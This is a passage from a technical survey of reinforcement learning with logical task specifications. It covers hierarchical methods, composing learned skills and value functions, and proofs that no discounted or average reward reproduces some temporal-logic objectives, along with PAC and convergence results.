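P_π gives the probabilities of the states in which policy π ends, and V is the sub-task's own value. The left side adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a sub-task can end in two states worth 1 and 0.99. A policy that always ends in the second state is within 0.01 of the best, but it never ends where the best policy does, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.02. The other condition requires that a policy that is nearly optimal for the sub-task collect nearly the same reward for the whole task as the sub-task's optimal policy. In every case known to satisfy both conditions, the best policy for each sub-task ends in a single state with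 probability 1.

Let n be the number of rooms, S the number of positions in a room, A the number of actions, H the number of calls in a run and h the number of steps in each call. To find a policy within ε of the target when the total reward is at most 1, HBPI-UCRL needs at most about

S·A·H²·h² / ε²

runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for the matching algorithm without a hierarchy is n times as large. The saving comes from the identical rooms, since a step in one room also provides information about all the others. For larger rewards, the hierarchical bound is lower only if h² is less than n.

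However, the two algorithms have different targets. HBPI-UCRL looks for the best way to choose among sub-tasks that each follow their own best policy. The resulting policy can be worse than the best flat policy.

In tests with deterministic moves and rooms of 3 × 3 squares, the number of runs before HBPI-UCRL stopped grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to test at 11 × 11 rooms, while HBPI-UCRL handled 18 × 18. With few rooms, HBPI-UCRL found a good enough policy sooner than the flat algorithm but took longer to confirm that it was good enough.

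### Ending a sub-task and interrupting it

Once a robot has chosen the sub-task "leave by the far door", it normally keeps going until it gets there. If it slips on the floor and slides to within one step of the near door, leaving by the near door may now be better. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, October 2026) analyses what the agent loses by not reconsidering. "Semi-Markov" refers to decisions that last for a varying number of steps.

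Their analysis separates the end of a task from the interruption of a decision, which most methods treat as the same event. A task ends when its own objective is complete, and this determines which rewards its policy learns from. A decision is interrupted when control returns to a higher level, which can happen at any step without changing the task's objective. An agent can therefore run each sub-task to its end or choose a sub-task again at every step, with the same rewards in both cases.

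In Liu and Jing's grid example, the agent pays 1 per step to reach a goal, and at a marked position there is a 50% chance of an extra move. The expected returns depend on what the top-level policy is optimal for and on how the agent then carries it out:

| Top-level policy optimal for | Each sub-task runs to its end | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running sub-tasks to their end | −12 | −11 |
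| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first policy choose at every step saves one step on average, because the extra move can make a different sub-task the best one and the agent can now switch to it. Optimising the policy for choosing at every step saves three more steps. This second policy does worst when sub-tasks run to their end, because it relies on being able to switch before then.

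Choosing at every step is guaranteed to be at least as good as the original way of acting only if the hierarchy meets a compatibility condition and the top-level policy is optimal for the original way of acting, with all other policies held fixed. The hierarchy is compatible if it has just two levels, with a top policy that chooses sub-tasks and sub-tasks that choose moves, or if the task can itself call everything that any sub-task below it can call. The book hierarchy fails this condition because the book task can call "make paper" but not "reach the press".

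Liu and Jing give a counterexample with more levels, where choosing again from above makes the result worse. This can happen with the two doors. Suppose the top task calls "leave the room", which calls either "go to the near door" or "go to the far door". The robot starts 3 steps from the far door and 4 from the near one, so the room's policy picks the far door, which also suits the top task. Then the robot slips to a square 4 steps from the far door and 3 from the near one. If it continues to the far door, it needs 4 + 2 = 6 more steps. If it chooses again, the room's policy switches to the near door, and it needs 3 + 10 = 13. The top task can't prevent this, because it can't call "go to the far door" directly.

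Choosing a sub-task at every step from the start of training didn't work well in Liu and Jing's experiments. An agent that never commits to a sub-task explores less effectively, and other sub-tasks keep interrupting the one it is trying to learn. Their preferred method runs each sub-task to its end when collecting experience, but learns values for an agent that chooses at every step.

In a four-room grid with eight sub-policies, where a random move replaced one feasible move in three, the standard method needed 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. Choosing a sub-policy at every step after training reduced this to 23.4, and also changing what the agent learned reduced it to 16.8. For a simulated four-legged robot in a randomised environment, choosing at every step after training raised the success rate from 49% to 72%. In three other robot tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage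 points. On HalfCheetah, where the agents continued training with a new choice at every step, average returns rose by 0.5% with two sub-policies and 7.4% with eight, both small compared with the spread between runs.

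## Reusing learned skills and values in new compositions

A compiled reward works for only one task. If the designer asks for a map instead of a book, the compiler can produce the new reward machine at once, but the agent still has to train on it. Hierarchies of machines let an agent reuse its paper policy across tasks. Other methods go further and build the solution to a new task mainly from policies or values the agent has already learned.

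### A graph of learned policies

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiRL, an algorithm that turns a specification in SPECTRL's language into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, such as the squares where "cane" is true. Each edge is the sub-task of getting from one region to the next. "Achieve b" gives a single edge, and "ensuring" adds a condition that the agent must satisfy on every edge. A sequence joins the end of one graph to the start of the next, and "or" merges the starting points of two graphs.

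SPECTRL has no "and" between tasks, so the graph for the book task needs a branch for each order of paper and leather. One branch starts with the cane and the other with the hide, and they meet at the table. The graph has ten vertices and ten edges, and every edge includes the ban on lava.

The better branch depends on the map and can't be read from the graph, so DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and measures how often it succeeds. An edge whose policy succeeds with probability P gets a weight of −log P, so adding the weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 have weights of 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 0.33, equivalent to a success rate of 0.72.

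Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the cheapest path through a graph, normally needs all the costs in advance. DiRL trains the policies during the search, in a loop:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. Run the policies along that path and record the states in which the agent arrives.
3. Train a policy for each edge that leaves the vertex, starting from those states, and estimate its success rate.

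The search ends when it picks a final vertex, so the agent may never have to train the edges of an unpromising branch.

The arrival states matter because an edge can be easy from one part of a region and hard from another. On the map with two presses from the previous section, the agent survives the walk from press A to the hide half the time and the walk from press B every time. If training started equally often from each press, the estimated success rate would be 75%, but an agent that always arrives at press A succeeds only 50% of the time. A neural network trained on the wrong starting states may also choose poor actions in the states it reaches later.

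### What DiRL's plan optimises

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if a path to a final vertex has cost c, following the policies along it satisfies the specification with probability at least e^(−c). The probability can be higher because a run that strays from the planned path may still satisfy the specification another way. DiRL therefore aims to maximise a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. This objective has no discounting, so it doesn't favour the short route beside the lava.

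The result can still be worse than the best policy. Each edge's policy maximises its own success rate, so the policy for reaching a press still goes to press A. The designer can fix this by writing "press A or press B", which gives each press its own vertex. The search then compares the overall success rates, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for press A and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for press B, and chooses press B.

Dijkstra's algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to find the shortest path, because an edge's weight now depends on the path the agent took to reach it. A path into a region with a slightly higher total weight might leave the agent better placed for the rest of the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues call their search order an effective heuristic. They also point out that DiRL commits to one path for all runs. If the agent sometimes starts near the cane and sometimes near the hide, it can't choose its branch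 accordingly.

In the main experiments with DiRL, an agent had to move through 16 connected rooms under five specifications of increasing length. Each segment of a specification required reaching one of two rooms and then a third, while avoiding an obstacle. DiRL quickly learned good policies for all five, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the baselines got beyond the second specification. These included SPECTRL, QRM, the hierarchical method for reward machines, and a method that used a graded score for the whole run. They were also ineffective at making a simulated robot arm pick up and place a block.

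Besides planning, DiRL had the advantage of being able to restart the simulator from any state it had already seen, so the agent could practise a late edge without first completing the earlier ones. This is rarely possible on a real robot. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the earlier policies to reach the starting region each time, which would take more steps.

### Logic on value functions

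Each edge policy in DiRL fits only one combination of goal and constraint. A policy for reaching the press without touching lava is of little use for a task that also forbids the hide. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) instead combines value functions, so that the agent can act on a new combination without training on it.

One of their environments is a grid of four rooms with a goal in the middle of each. The agent learns two base tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room". Only the top-left room satisfies both, but an ordinary value function reflects only the best goal for its own task. From the bottom-right room, the nearest top goal is in the top-right room and the nearest left goal is in the bottom-left room, so neither function contains information about the top-left room.

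The remedy is an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which has a separate value for each goal g. When the agent is learning about g, it gets a very large penalty for ending in any other goal. The operators then work on each goal separately:

- "A or B" takes the larger of the two values.
- "A and B" takes the smaller.
- "Not A" takes Q_all + Q_none − Q_A, where Q_all is the value function for a task that wants every goal and Q_none is the one for a task that wants none.

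The agent chooses the action with the highest value for any goal. Suppose each step costs 0.1, a wanted goal pays 2 and an unwanted one pays −0.1. For an agent in the bottom-right room, the best values might be:

| Goal | Steps away | Top | Left | Top and left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bottom left | 10 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
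| Bottom right | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The highest value in the last column is 0.4, so the agent heads for the top-left room. With ordinary value functions, it would have only the maximum of the "top" column, 1.1, and the maximum of the "left" column, 1.0. The smaller of these, 1.0, is too high and belongs to the wrong room.

Two base tasks are enough for all 16 possible combinations of the four goals. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on images from a video game in two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without further training.

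The agent doesn't even need to learn the base tasks. In the table, a goal's value is 2 minus the penalty for walking there if the task includes the goal, and −0.1 minus the same penalty if it doesn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that Q_all and Q_none are therefore enough. Once the agent has learned how to reach every goal, a program can use the logic to work out which goals the task includes and look up the matching values. In their grid tests, this approach learned faster than the one with base tasks. In the video game, both reached similar returns, but the base tasks needed more training in total.

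### Conditions for exact composition

The composed values are exact if the tasks share the same states, actions and transition rules, the environment is deterministic, and rewards differ only at the goals, where episodes end. The theory also assumes no discounting. The full algebra, in which the usual laws of logic hold, also requires that a goal have only two possible rewards.

Chance breaks the method because the best action for a set of goals may not be the best for any single goal in it. Suppose either of two presses will do, and the agent has three actions:

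| Action | Ends at press A | Ends at press B | Ends at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Right | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0% |

"Middle" always reaches a press. But "left" is better for press A alone and "right" is better for press B alone, so an agent that takes the highest value for any one goal chooses "left" or "right" and fails 40% of the time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every non-empty set of goals has a different best action, which for 16 goals means 65,535 sets. No method that combines a small number of value functions by taking maximums or averages can cover all these cases.

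Small amounts of randomness seem to do little harm to composed policies in practice. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability between 0 and 0.5, on a grid with 16 goals. The composed policies earned close to the best possible return when slips were rare and fell further below it as slips became more common. In earlier tests with randomness, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found policies that were optimal or very close to it.

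### Skill machines and the order of events

The Boolean task algebra can express "reach a square with both cane and hide" but not an ordered task such as "cane, then press". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds ordering with a finite-state machine. This machine has the same states as the task's reward machine, but each state selects a skill instead of giving a reward.

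The agent builds every skill from primitives, one for each event label. A primitive is an extended value function for stopping when its label is true. The goals are now combinations of labels. The agent also remembers whether certain labels, called constraints, have changed since the skill began. This memory lets it aim for "press, and no lava along the way". Without it, the agent could cross lava on its way to the press and still stop on a square where "press and not lava" is true. The book task needs seven primitives: five for the stations, one for the lava, and one for the lava constraint.

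To choose the skills, a program runs value iteration on the reward machine, as Camacho and colleagues did to get potentials. In each state, it selects the skill for reaching the transition with the highest value while avoiding transitions with a value of zero, such as the one into "failed". At the start of the book task, the transitions for cane and hide have equal value, so the program picks one regardless of which is closer, and the resulting policy is only recursively optimal.

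Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the policy completes the task if the agent can satisfy every transition's condition from every state. This reachability condition is easy to violate by accident. The compiled book machine has a transition for cane and hide becoming true in the same step, which ranks above the one for cane alone because it skips a stage. If the two stations are on different squares, the skill machine directs the agent toward an impossible combination. The designer has to remove such transitions first.

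In an office grid, the agent learned 11 primitives in 100,000 steps and used them for four tasks. The longest was to deliver all the mail, then deliver coffee for as long as people were in the office, and then patrol the rooms, all without breaking a decoration. The skill machines came close to the best final performance without any training on these tasks. On the longest task, ordinary Q-learning failed completely and CRM didn't learn within the 400,000-step limit, but the hierarchical method did. In a video game, where the primitives were neural networks, the composed policies were close to optimal on average, but on the harder tasks small errors in the skills sometimes accumulated and made the agent fail.

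The agent can also improve on a skill machine by running ordinary Q-learning on the new task. It compares the weighted values of the composed skill with those learned so far, and uses the skill to choose actions wherever the skill's value is higher. The composed values affect only which actions the agent tries, so Q-learning keeps its usual guarantee as long as the agent continues to explore. In the office, this combination performed best whenever the skill machine alone was not optimal.

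### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses composed values as potentials for reward shaping. The agent still has to train on every new task, but it can handle any reward machine over the labels it knows. Li and colleagues note that earlier zero-shot methods required a fixed, finite set of goal states.

The agent first learns from recorded runs in which every state comes with its correct labels. It trains a classifier to recognise the labels and learns a value function for each label and for each label's negation, so n labels require 2n value functions. V_x(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s if the agent gets a reward of 1 for making x true. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent can certainly reach the cane in eight steps has a value of 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

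For a condition with several labels, the program takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". It then estimates the value of being in environment state s and machine state u as

V(s, u) ≈ max over transitions of [V_φ(s) · (r + γ·v(u′))],

where φ is the transition's condition, r its reward and u′ the machine state it leads to. The number v(u′) is a rough value for the remaining stages, which comes from value iteration on the machine alone. Since a transition takes many steps in the real environment, this calculation discounts each one heavily, as if it took 10 steps in the grid tests and 400 in the robot tests.

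In the book task, suppose the cane and the hide are 20 squares apart on a corridor and the agent is between them, 8 steps from the cane and 12 from the hide. Counting ten steps for each later event and considering only single events, the formula gives

- cane first: 0.99⁸ × 0.99 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.61
- hide first: 0.99¹² × 0.99 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The potential is the larger number, 0.61. A step towards the cane earns a shaping reward of 0, and a step away from it earns about −0.012. Potentials from the machine alone would give both steps the same shaping reward.

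### When the composed value is wrong

Now add the transition for cane and hide together, which leads straight to the state with both. The smaller of 0.99⁸ and 0.99¹² is 0.89, so the program treats "cane and hide" as easy to reach. Its true value is 0, because no square has both. Only three events would remain after this transition, so it gets an estimate of

0.99¹² × 0.99 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.65,

which is higher than the estimate for going to the cane. A step towards the cane now earns about −0.013, while a step towards the middle of the corridor earns 0. The potential has a peak halfway between the two stations, where there is nothing to do.

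The Boolean task algebra avoids this mistake because it keeps a value for each goal, and no goal would have a high value for both tasks. The value functions in Ground-Compose-Reinforce record how easy each label is to reach, but not where it can be reached. Taking the smaller value for "and" can therefore give an estimate that is too high, though never too low if the separate values are correct. Taking the larger value for "or" can give an estimate that is too low, as in the example with the two presses, but never too high. The formula also ignores that another transition could happen first, such as a fall into lava on the way to the cane.

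If the event labels are correct, none of these errors changes which policy is best. The composed values enter the reward only as a potential, so by the shaping theorem they cancel over a complete run. An agent that walks to the false peak in the middle of the corridor gains shaping reward there, but loses it again on the way to the cane. It may waste a lot of training there, but only the finished book gives reward that doesn't cancel. Wrong event labels are more serious because they change the rewards that the reward machine itself gives.

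### Data, tasks and ablations

Li and colleagues tested the method in two environments. The first was an 8 × 8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours, where the agent learned its values from 5,000 runs of random moves. The second was a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The researchers steered the arm by hand and recorded 350 runs, none of which involved deliberate contact with more than one box.

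They then removed parts of the shaping to see what it contributed. The table gives average returns over five training runs for the four tasks that have results for all three versions. The highest possible return is 1, except in the box-holding task, where the agent earns 1 per step.

| Task | Composed potentials | Potentials from the machine alone | No shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
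| Visit a red, a blue and a green object in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Lift the red box and hold it | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

Potentials from the machine alone were nearly as good in the grid, where random moves often reach an object. They did not help the robot, which almost never picks up a box by chance, so the machine rarely changes state. Li and colleagues call this problem propositional sparsity.

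The best recorded run held the red box for 736 steps, about half the trained agent's average. The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which no recorded run had done. Three other methods trained on the same data scored 0 on every robot task. Two imitated recorded behaviour and one predicted rewards directly. None had a reward machine to track progress, so these comparisons show the benefit of the whole approach, not of the composed values in particular.

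The robot's value functions were rough because they learned to predict the returns in the recorded runs, which reflected how well a person had steered the arm rather than how well the best policy could do. A more sophisticated method for estimating the best policy's values performed worse, probably because there was so little data.

Li and colleagues also departed from the theorem in their experiments by leaving γ out of the shaping reward, because training went significantly better without it. As with HPRS, part of the potential then fails to cancel, so despite the good results there is no guarantee that the best policy stayed the same. Each new task also took between 2.5 and 20 million training steps, while a skill machine can attempt a new task immediately.

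## When no reward reproduces the specification

In the first section, setting γ = 1 stopped the agent from preferring the short route beside the lava, but that fix relied on a step limit. "Eventually make the book" has no deadline, and "keep returning to the press forever" never ends. For such specifications, it isn't obvious that a suitable reward exists.

The test is still optimality preservation as Alur and colleagues define it, and it must hold for any transition probabilities. The translation from specification to reward may also use the states, actions, starting state and labels. The reward may favour one policy that is optimal for the specification over another, for example because it is faster.

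### Why discounting fails for "eventually"

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when b first happens, with γ = 0.99. Certain success after 100 steps has an expected return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A 50% chance of success after one step has an expected return of about 0.50, so the agent chooses it, even though this halves the probability of satisfying the specification.

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward reproduces the specification "eventually b", even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Their proof uses an environment with two choices. One leads directly to b with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The other is to wait at a gate that opens onto b with probability q at each step. The designer has to fix the reward and the discount factor γ without knowing p or q.

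1. If p = 1 and q = 0, the direct choice always succeeds and waiting never does. The reward must therefore give the direct choice a higher return, by some margin.
2. Now let q be tiny but positive. The agent almost certainly spends the first few thousand steps waiting, and discounting makes everything after that nearly worthless. The return from waiting barely changes.
3. Let p be slightly below 1. If the change is small enough, the direct choice still has the higher return.

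The gate eventually opens, so waiting succeeds with probability 1, while the direct choice sometimes fails. The reward still ranks the direct choice above waiting.

The mistake can be large. With a reward of 1 at b, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the value of waiting is about 0.09, less than that of a direct choice that succeeds one time in ten. Increasing γ to 0.9999 raises the value of waiting to 0.91, but a gate with q = 0.00001 lowers it to 0.09 again. A similar argument rules out discounted rewards for "always avoid b".

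### How depth makes it worse

Nested tasks take long enough for this to matter in ordinary environments. Suppose every task has three sub-tasks, the agent does them one after another, and each sub-task at the lowest level takes ten steps. Four levels then take 3⁴ × 10 = 810 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a policy that always succeeds has a return of about 0.0003.

The agent compares that return with the returns of other routes. A route that saves n steps looks better whenever its chance of success is above 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table applies this to a route 10% shorter than the one that always succeeds.

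| Levels | Steps | Return for certain success | Agent prefers the shorter route if it succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.40 | 91% |
| 3 | 270 | 0.07 | 76% |
| 4 | 810 | 0.0003 | 44% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 0.00000000002 | 9% |

With one level, the agent gives up at most 3% of its success rate to save a tenth of its time, but with five levels it would accept a route that fails nine times out of ten.

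### Average reward

Discounting isn't the only way to add up rewards over an endless run. The average reward of a policy is

lim inf as t → ∞ of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{t−1}) / t],

where the lower limit covers cases in which the average never settles. A delay of any finite length has no effect on this quantity.

For "eventually b", Alur and colleagues use a machine with two states. It gives a reward of 0 at every step until b happens and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches b after a million steps still averages 1 and a run that never reaches it averages 0, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of satisfying the specification. For "always avoid b", the machine gives 1 until b happens and 0 afterwards. Without a step limit, the book task works the same way if its machine gives 1 per step in "done" and 0 everywhere else. The drawback is that the reward doesn't favor finishing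 sooner, since finishing in 40 steps gives the same average as finishing in 40,000.

Maximizing average reward can select the wrong policy for "infinitely often b". Let b be a visit to the press, and suppose the reward is 1 per visit. One policy passes a gate that kills the agent half the time, but then keeps it at the press for good. Another always survives and visits the press once every 100 steps. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.01, although only the second policy satisfies the specification with certainty. The designer could give a reward of 1 on each of the 100 steps after a visit. This fixes the example, but fails on a map where the second policy can visit the press only once every 10,000 steps.

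Alur and colleagues prove that this always happens if the machine reads only labels and the designer must use the same machine in every environment. Such a machine has finitely many states, so if b does not occur for long enough, the machine must enter a loop that it would also follow if b never occurred again. Their proof makes occurrences of b so rare that the average reward is almost the same as in a run without b.

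### A machine that records the map

This left open whether a machine could work if the designer built it for a particular set of states, actions and labels. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can, for every ω-regular specification. An ω-regular specification is a set of infinite label sequences that a finite automaton can recognise by which of its states it visits infinitely often. Everything expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL) is ω-regular.

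The machine needs memory even when the designer knows the whole environment. One example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on a long-run average, so a reward that depends only on the current step gives the same average to a car that visits once and then idles as to one that only idles.

Their construction uses end components. An end component is a set of states, with certain actions allowed in each, where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Some end components are accepting, and with probability 1, a run satisfies the specification exactly when it settles in one of these. If the reward were 1 for every step inside an accepting end component, the agent could collect it without satisfying the specification. For example, if a component consists of the press and the square next to it, the agent could stay on that square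 forever and never visit the press.

Le and colleagues therefore choose one action for each state in the component, so that an agent following these actions keeps returning to the press. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step only while the agent follows them, and gives no reward after the first deviation. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, this machine needs just one more state than the automaton for the specification.

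If the designer doesn't know this either, the machine keeps a list of the transitions it has observed and works out the end components from it. A slip into lava may reveal that a supposedly closed region has an exit. When the machine observes a new transition, it recalculates the end components and clears any earlier deviation. The agent can't keep getting reward from a wrong guess about a region forever, because if it stays there, it will with probability 1 eventually see every transition its actions can cause.

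A policy's average reward under this machine is never higher than its satisfaction probability. For every policy, there is also a policy, possibly a different one, whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

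The translation needs the states, actions and labels, but no probabilities. It requires a lot of memory, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially. On the 7 × 7 map, the book task has 1,764 combinations of position, direction and progress while it is still running, with three actions in each. Even if every action had only one possible result, there would be 2⁵²⁹² possible lists. A program can easily store any one of them, but a tabular learner would need separate values for each list it came across.

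### Learning from a series of discounted problems

Le and colleagues learn from average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed chance of failure is 1/k². The chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

The method relies on a discounting threshold described in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023). Every finite decision process has a Blackwell discount factor, and for any γ above it, every policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal for average reward. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. The series passes the threshold even when its value is unknown.

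From some round onwards, every successful round produces an optimal policy. This settled another question Alur and colleagues had left open, whether any algorithm learns optimal policies for all LTL specifications in the limit. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) also criticise the method for having no implementation and for giving no insight into when optimal policies appear.

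### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Engineers would prefer a guarantee that bounds how many steps learning takes. An algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if after N steps its policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, where N depends only on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for "always avoid b". At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it.

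Their argument needs only two buttons. One opens a door to the goal with probability p each time the agent presses it, the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Until something opens, the agent can only guess which button is which. In N presses, the chance of seeing anything open is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and it follows that any algorithm with the guarantee needs

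N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 presses if p is 0.01, 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The algorithm isn't given p, so any N it uses will be too small if p is small enough.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem by giving rare events very little value. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, pressing the correct button forever has a value of about 0.0001. Either button is then close enough to optimal that the guarantee holds even if the agent always presses the wrong one.

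Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL objectives. In one test they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to have a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy. The number rose steeply as p fell, and the other algorithms and tasks gave similar results.

The difficulty is that a tiny change in the environment can reverse the best policy. For example, an agent on a narrow ledge above lava can stay safe forever by standing still if its footing is perfect. If it slips once in a million steps, standing still is certain to fail eventually, so even a leap with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching solid ground is better. An agent that learned a slightly wrong model could therefore leap from a safe ledge. Discounted returns, by contrast, change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. Alur and colleagues use this difference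 to prove that no step-by-step translation from such specifications to discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, even if the translation adds states to the environment.

### Setting a step limit

A fixed deadline removes both obstacles. If the book task must end within 1,000 steps, the first 1,000 steps determine whether each run succeeds, so setting γ = 1 gives the right reward and PAC algorithms exist. Aksaray and colleagues' method for signal temporal logic also works over a fixed horizon.

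The number of steps left then becomes part of the state, which increases the book task's 1,764 combinations to nearly 1.8 million. The deadline can also change the best policy. With a limit of 50 steps, the safe 60-step detour never succeeds, so the agent should take the 40-step route beside the lava. The designer has to estimate the length of a good run, which triples with every level in the table above.

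### Using two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a different discount in different states. Their reward for "infinitely often b" is 1 − γ₁ at each visit to an accepting state, where the discount factor is γ₁. All other states pay nothing and have a factor γ₂ closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, a run with endless visits would have a return of

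(1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1,

however far apart the visits were.

With both factors below 1, the spacing between visits matters again. If γ₁ is 0.99 and γ₂ is 0.99999, an agent that starts at the press and returns every 100 steps gets about 0.91, but one that returns every 10,000 steps gets only 0.10. An agent that makes 100 consecutive visits to the press and never returns gets 0.63, although it fails the specification. Higher factors correct this ranking, and the method works whenever both are high enough, but Alur and colleagues point out that how high they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. They found the same weakness in a related method, which ends a run with a small probability at each accepting state and maximises the chance that it ends this way.

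### Moving the discount factor closer to 1

Designers often choose a γ very close to 1. In the four-level task, suppose the best policy always succeeds in 810 steps and every other policy fails at least 1% of the time. Any γ above 0.99^(1/810) ≈ 0.999988 then ranks the best policy first, however quick the others are. With five levels, the threshold is about 0.999996. The designer rarely knows how long the best policy takes or the gap in success rates, which can be tiny. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between policies with different values. For an environment with four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. Real gaps are probably much larger, but the bound is too small to help choose γ.

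High discount factors also make learning harder. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) that convergence slows and most algorithms for discounted values become increasingly unstable. Over long horizons, the values of good and bad actions can also get so close that a neural network can't separate them. Even exact methods have to round numbers. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that in practice γ must be above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1, with an upper limit that depends on the implementation.

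### Knowing or guessing one more number

The two-button argument fails if the agent knows that no possible transition has a probability below, say, 0.001, because it can then work out how long to keep pressing. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that one additional parameter of the environment is enough for a PAC algorithm that covers all ω-regular specifications.

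*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) assumes a known minimum probability and bounds the agent's regret, which is the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K training episodes. This regret grows in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks, though halving it takes four times as many episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues object that an algorithm can meet this standard and still produce suboptimal policies infinitely often.

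Their own algorithm guesses the minimum probability. In stage k, the guess, the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure are all 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.001 and the best policy beats the next best by 0.01, both numbers are above 1/2ᵏ from stage 10 onwards. A policy within the allowed error is then exactly optimal. With probability 1, only finitely many later stages fail, so the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. As with the series of discounted problems, the agent doesn't know when this has happened.

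The number of runs the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of states, so the tested program uses practical shortcuts. On nine standard benchmarks, policy quality stopped changing at a median of stage 2. The proven bounds took much longer, and on one benchmark they began to close only around stage 16, long after the policy was optimal.

### Q-learning without a discount

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, published in October, drop the discount and keep almost everything else about Q-learning. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other final states at 0. Its update is the usual one without γ or a separate reward:

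Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The usual convergence proof needs γ below 1, because discounting shrinks every error by at least that factor. Chang and Bansal replace the discount with the time a run can take. Let T be the longest expected time to a final state, over all policies and starting states. They divide the error in each state by that state's own longest expected time, and an exact update then multiplies the largest of these scaled errors by at most 1 − 1/T. The agent doesn't need to know T. For T = 810 the factor is about 0.9988, so long tasks are still slow to learn, but the agent now learns the right values.

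The proof assumes that the agent can't put off the end of a run forever, meaning there are no end components outside the final states. The book task without a step limit breaks this assumption, since the agent can turn on the spot indefinitely. A standard remedy is to merge each end component into a single state. Chang and Bansal did this before training on three of their nine benchmarks, but it requires knowing which transitions are possible. They leave learning in arbitrary environments to future work.

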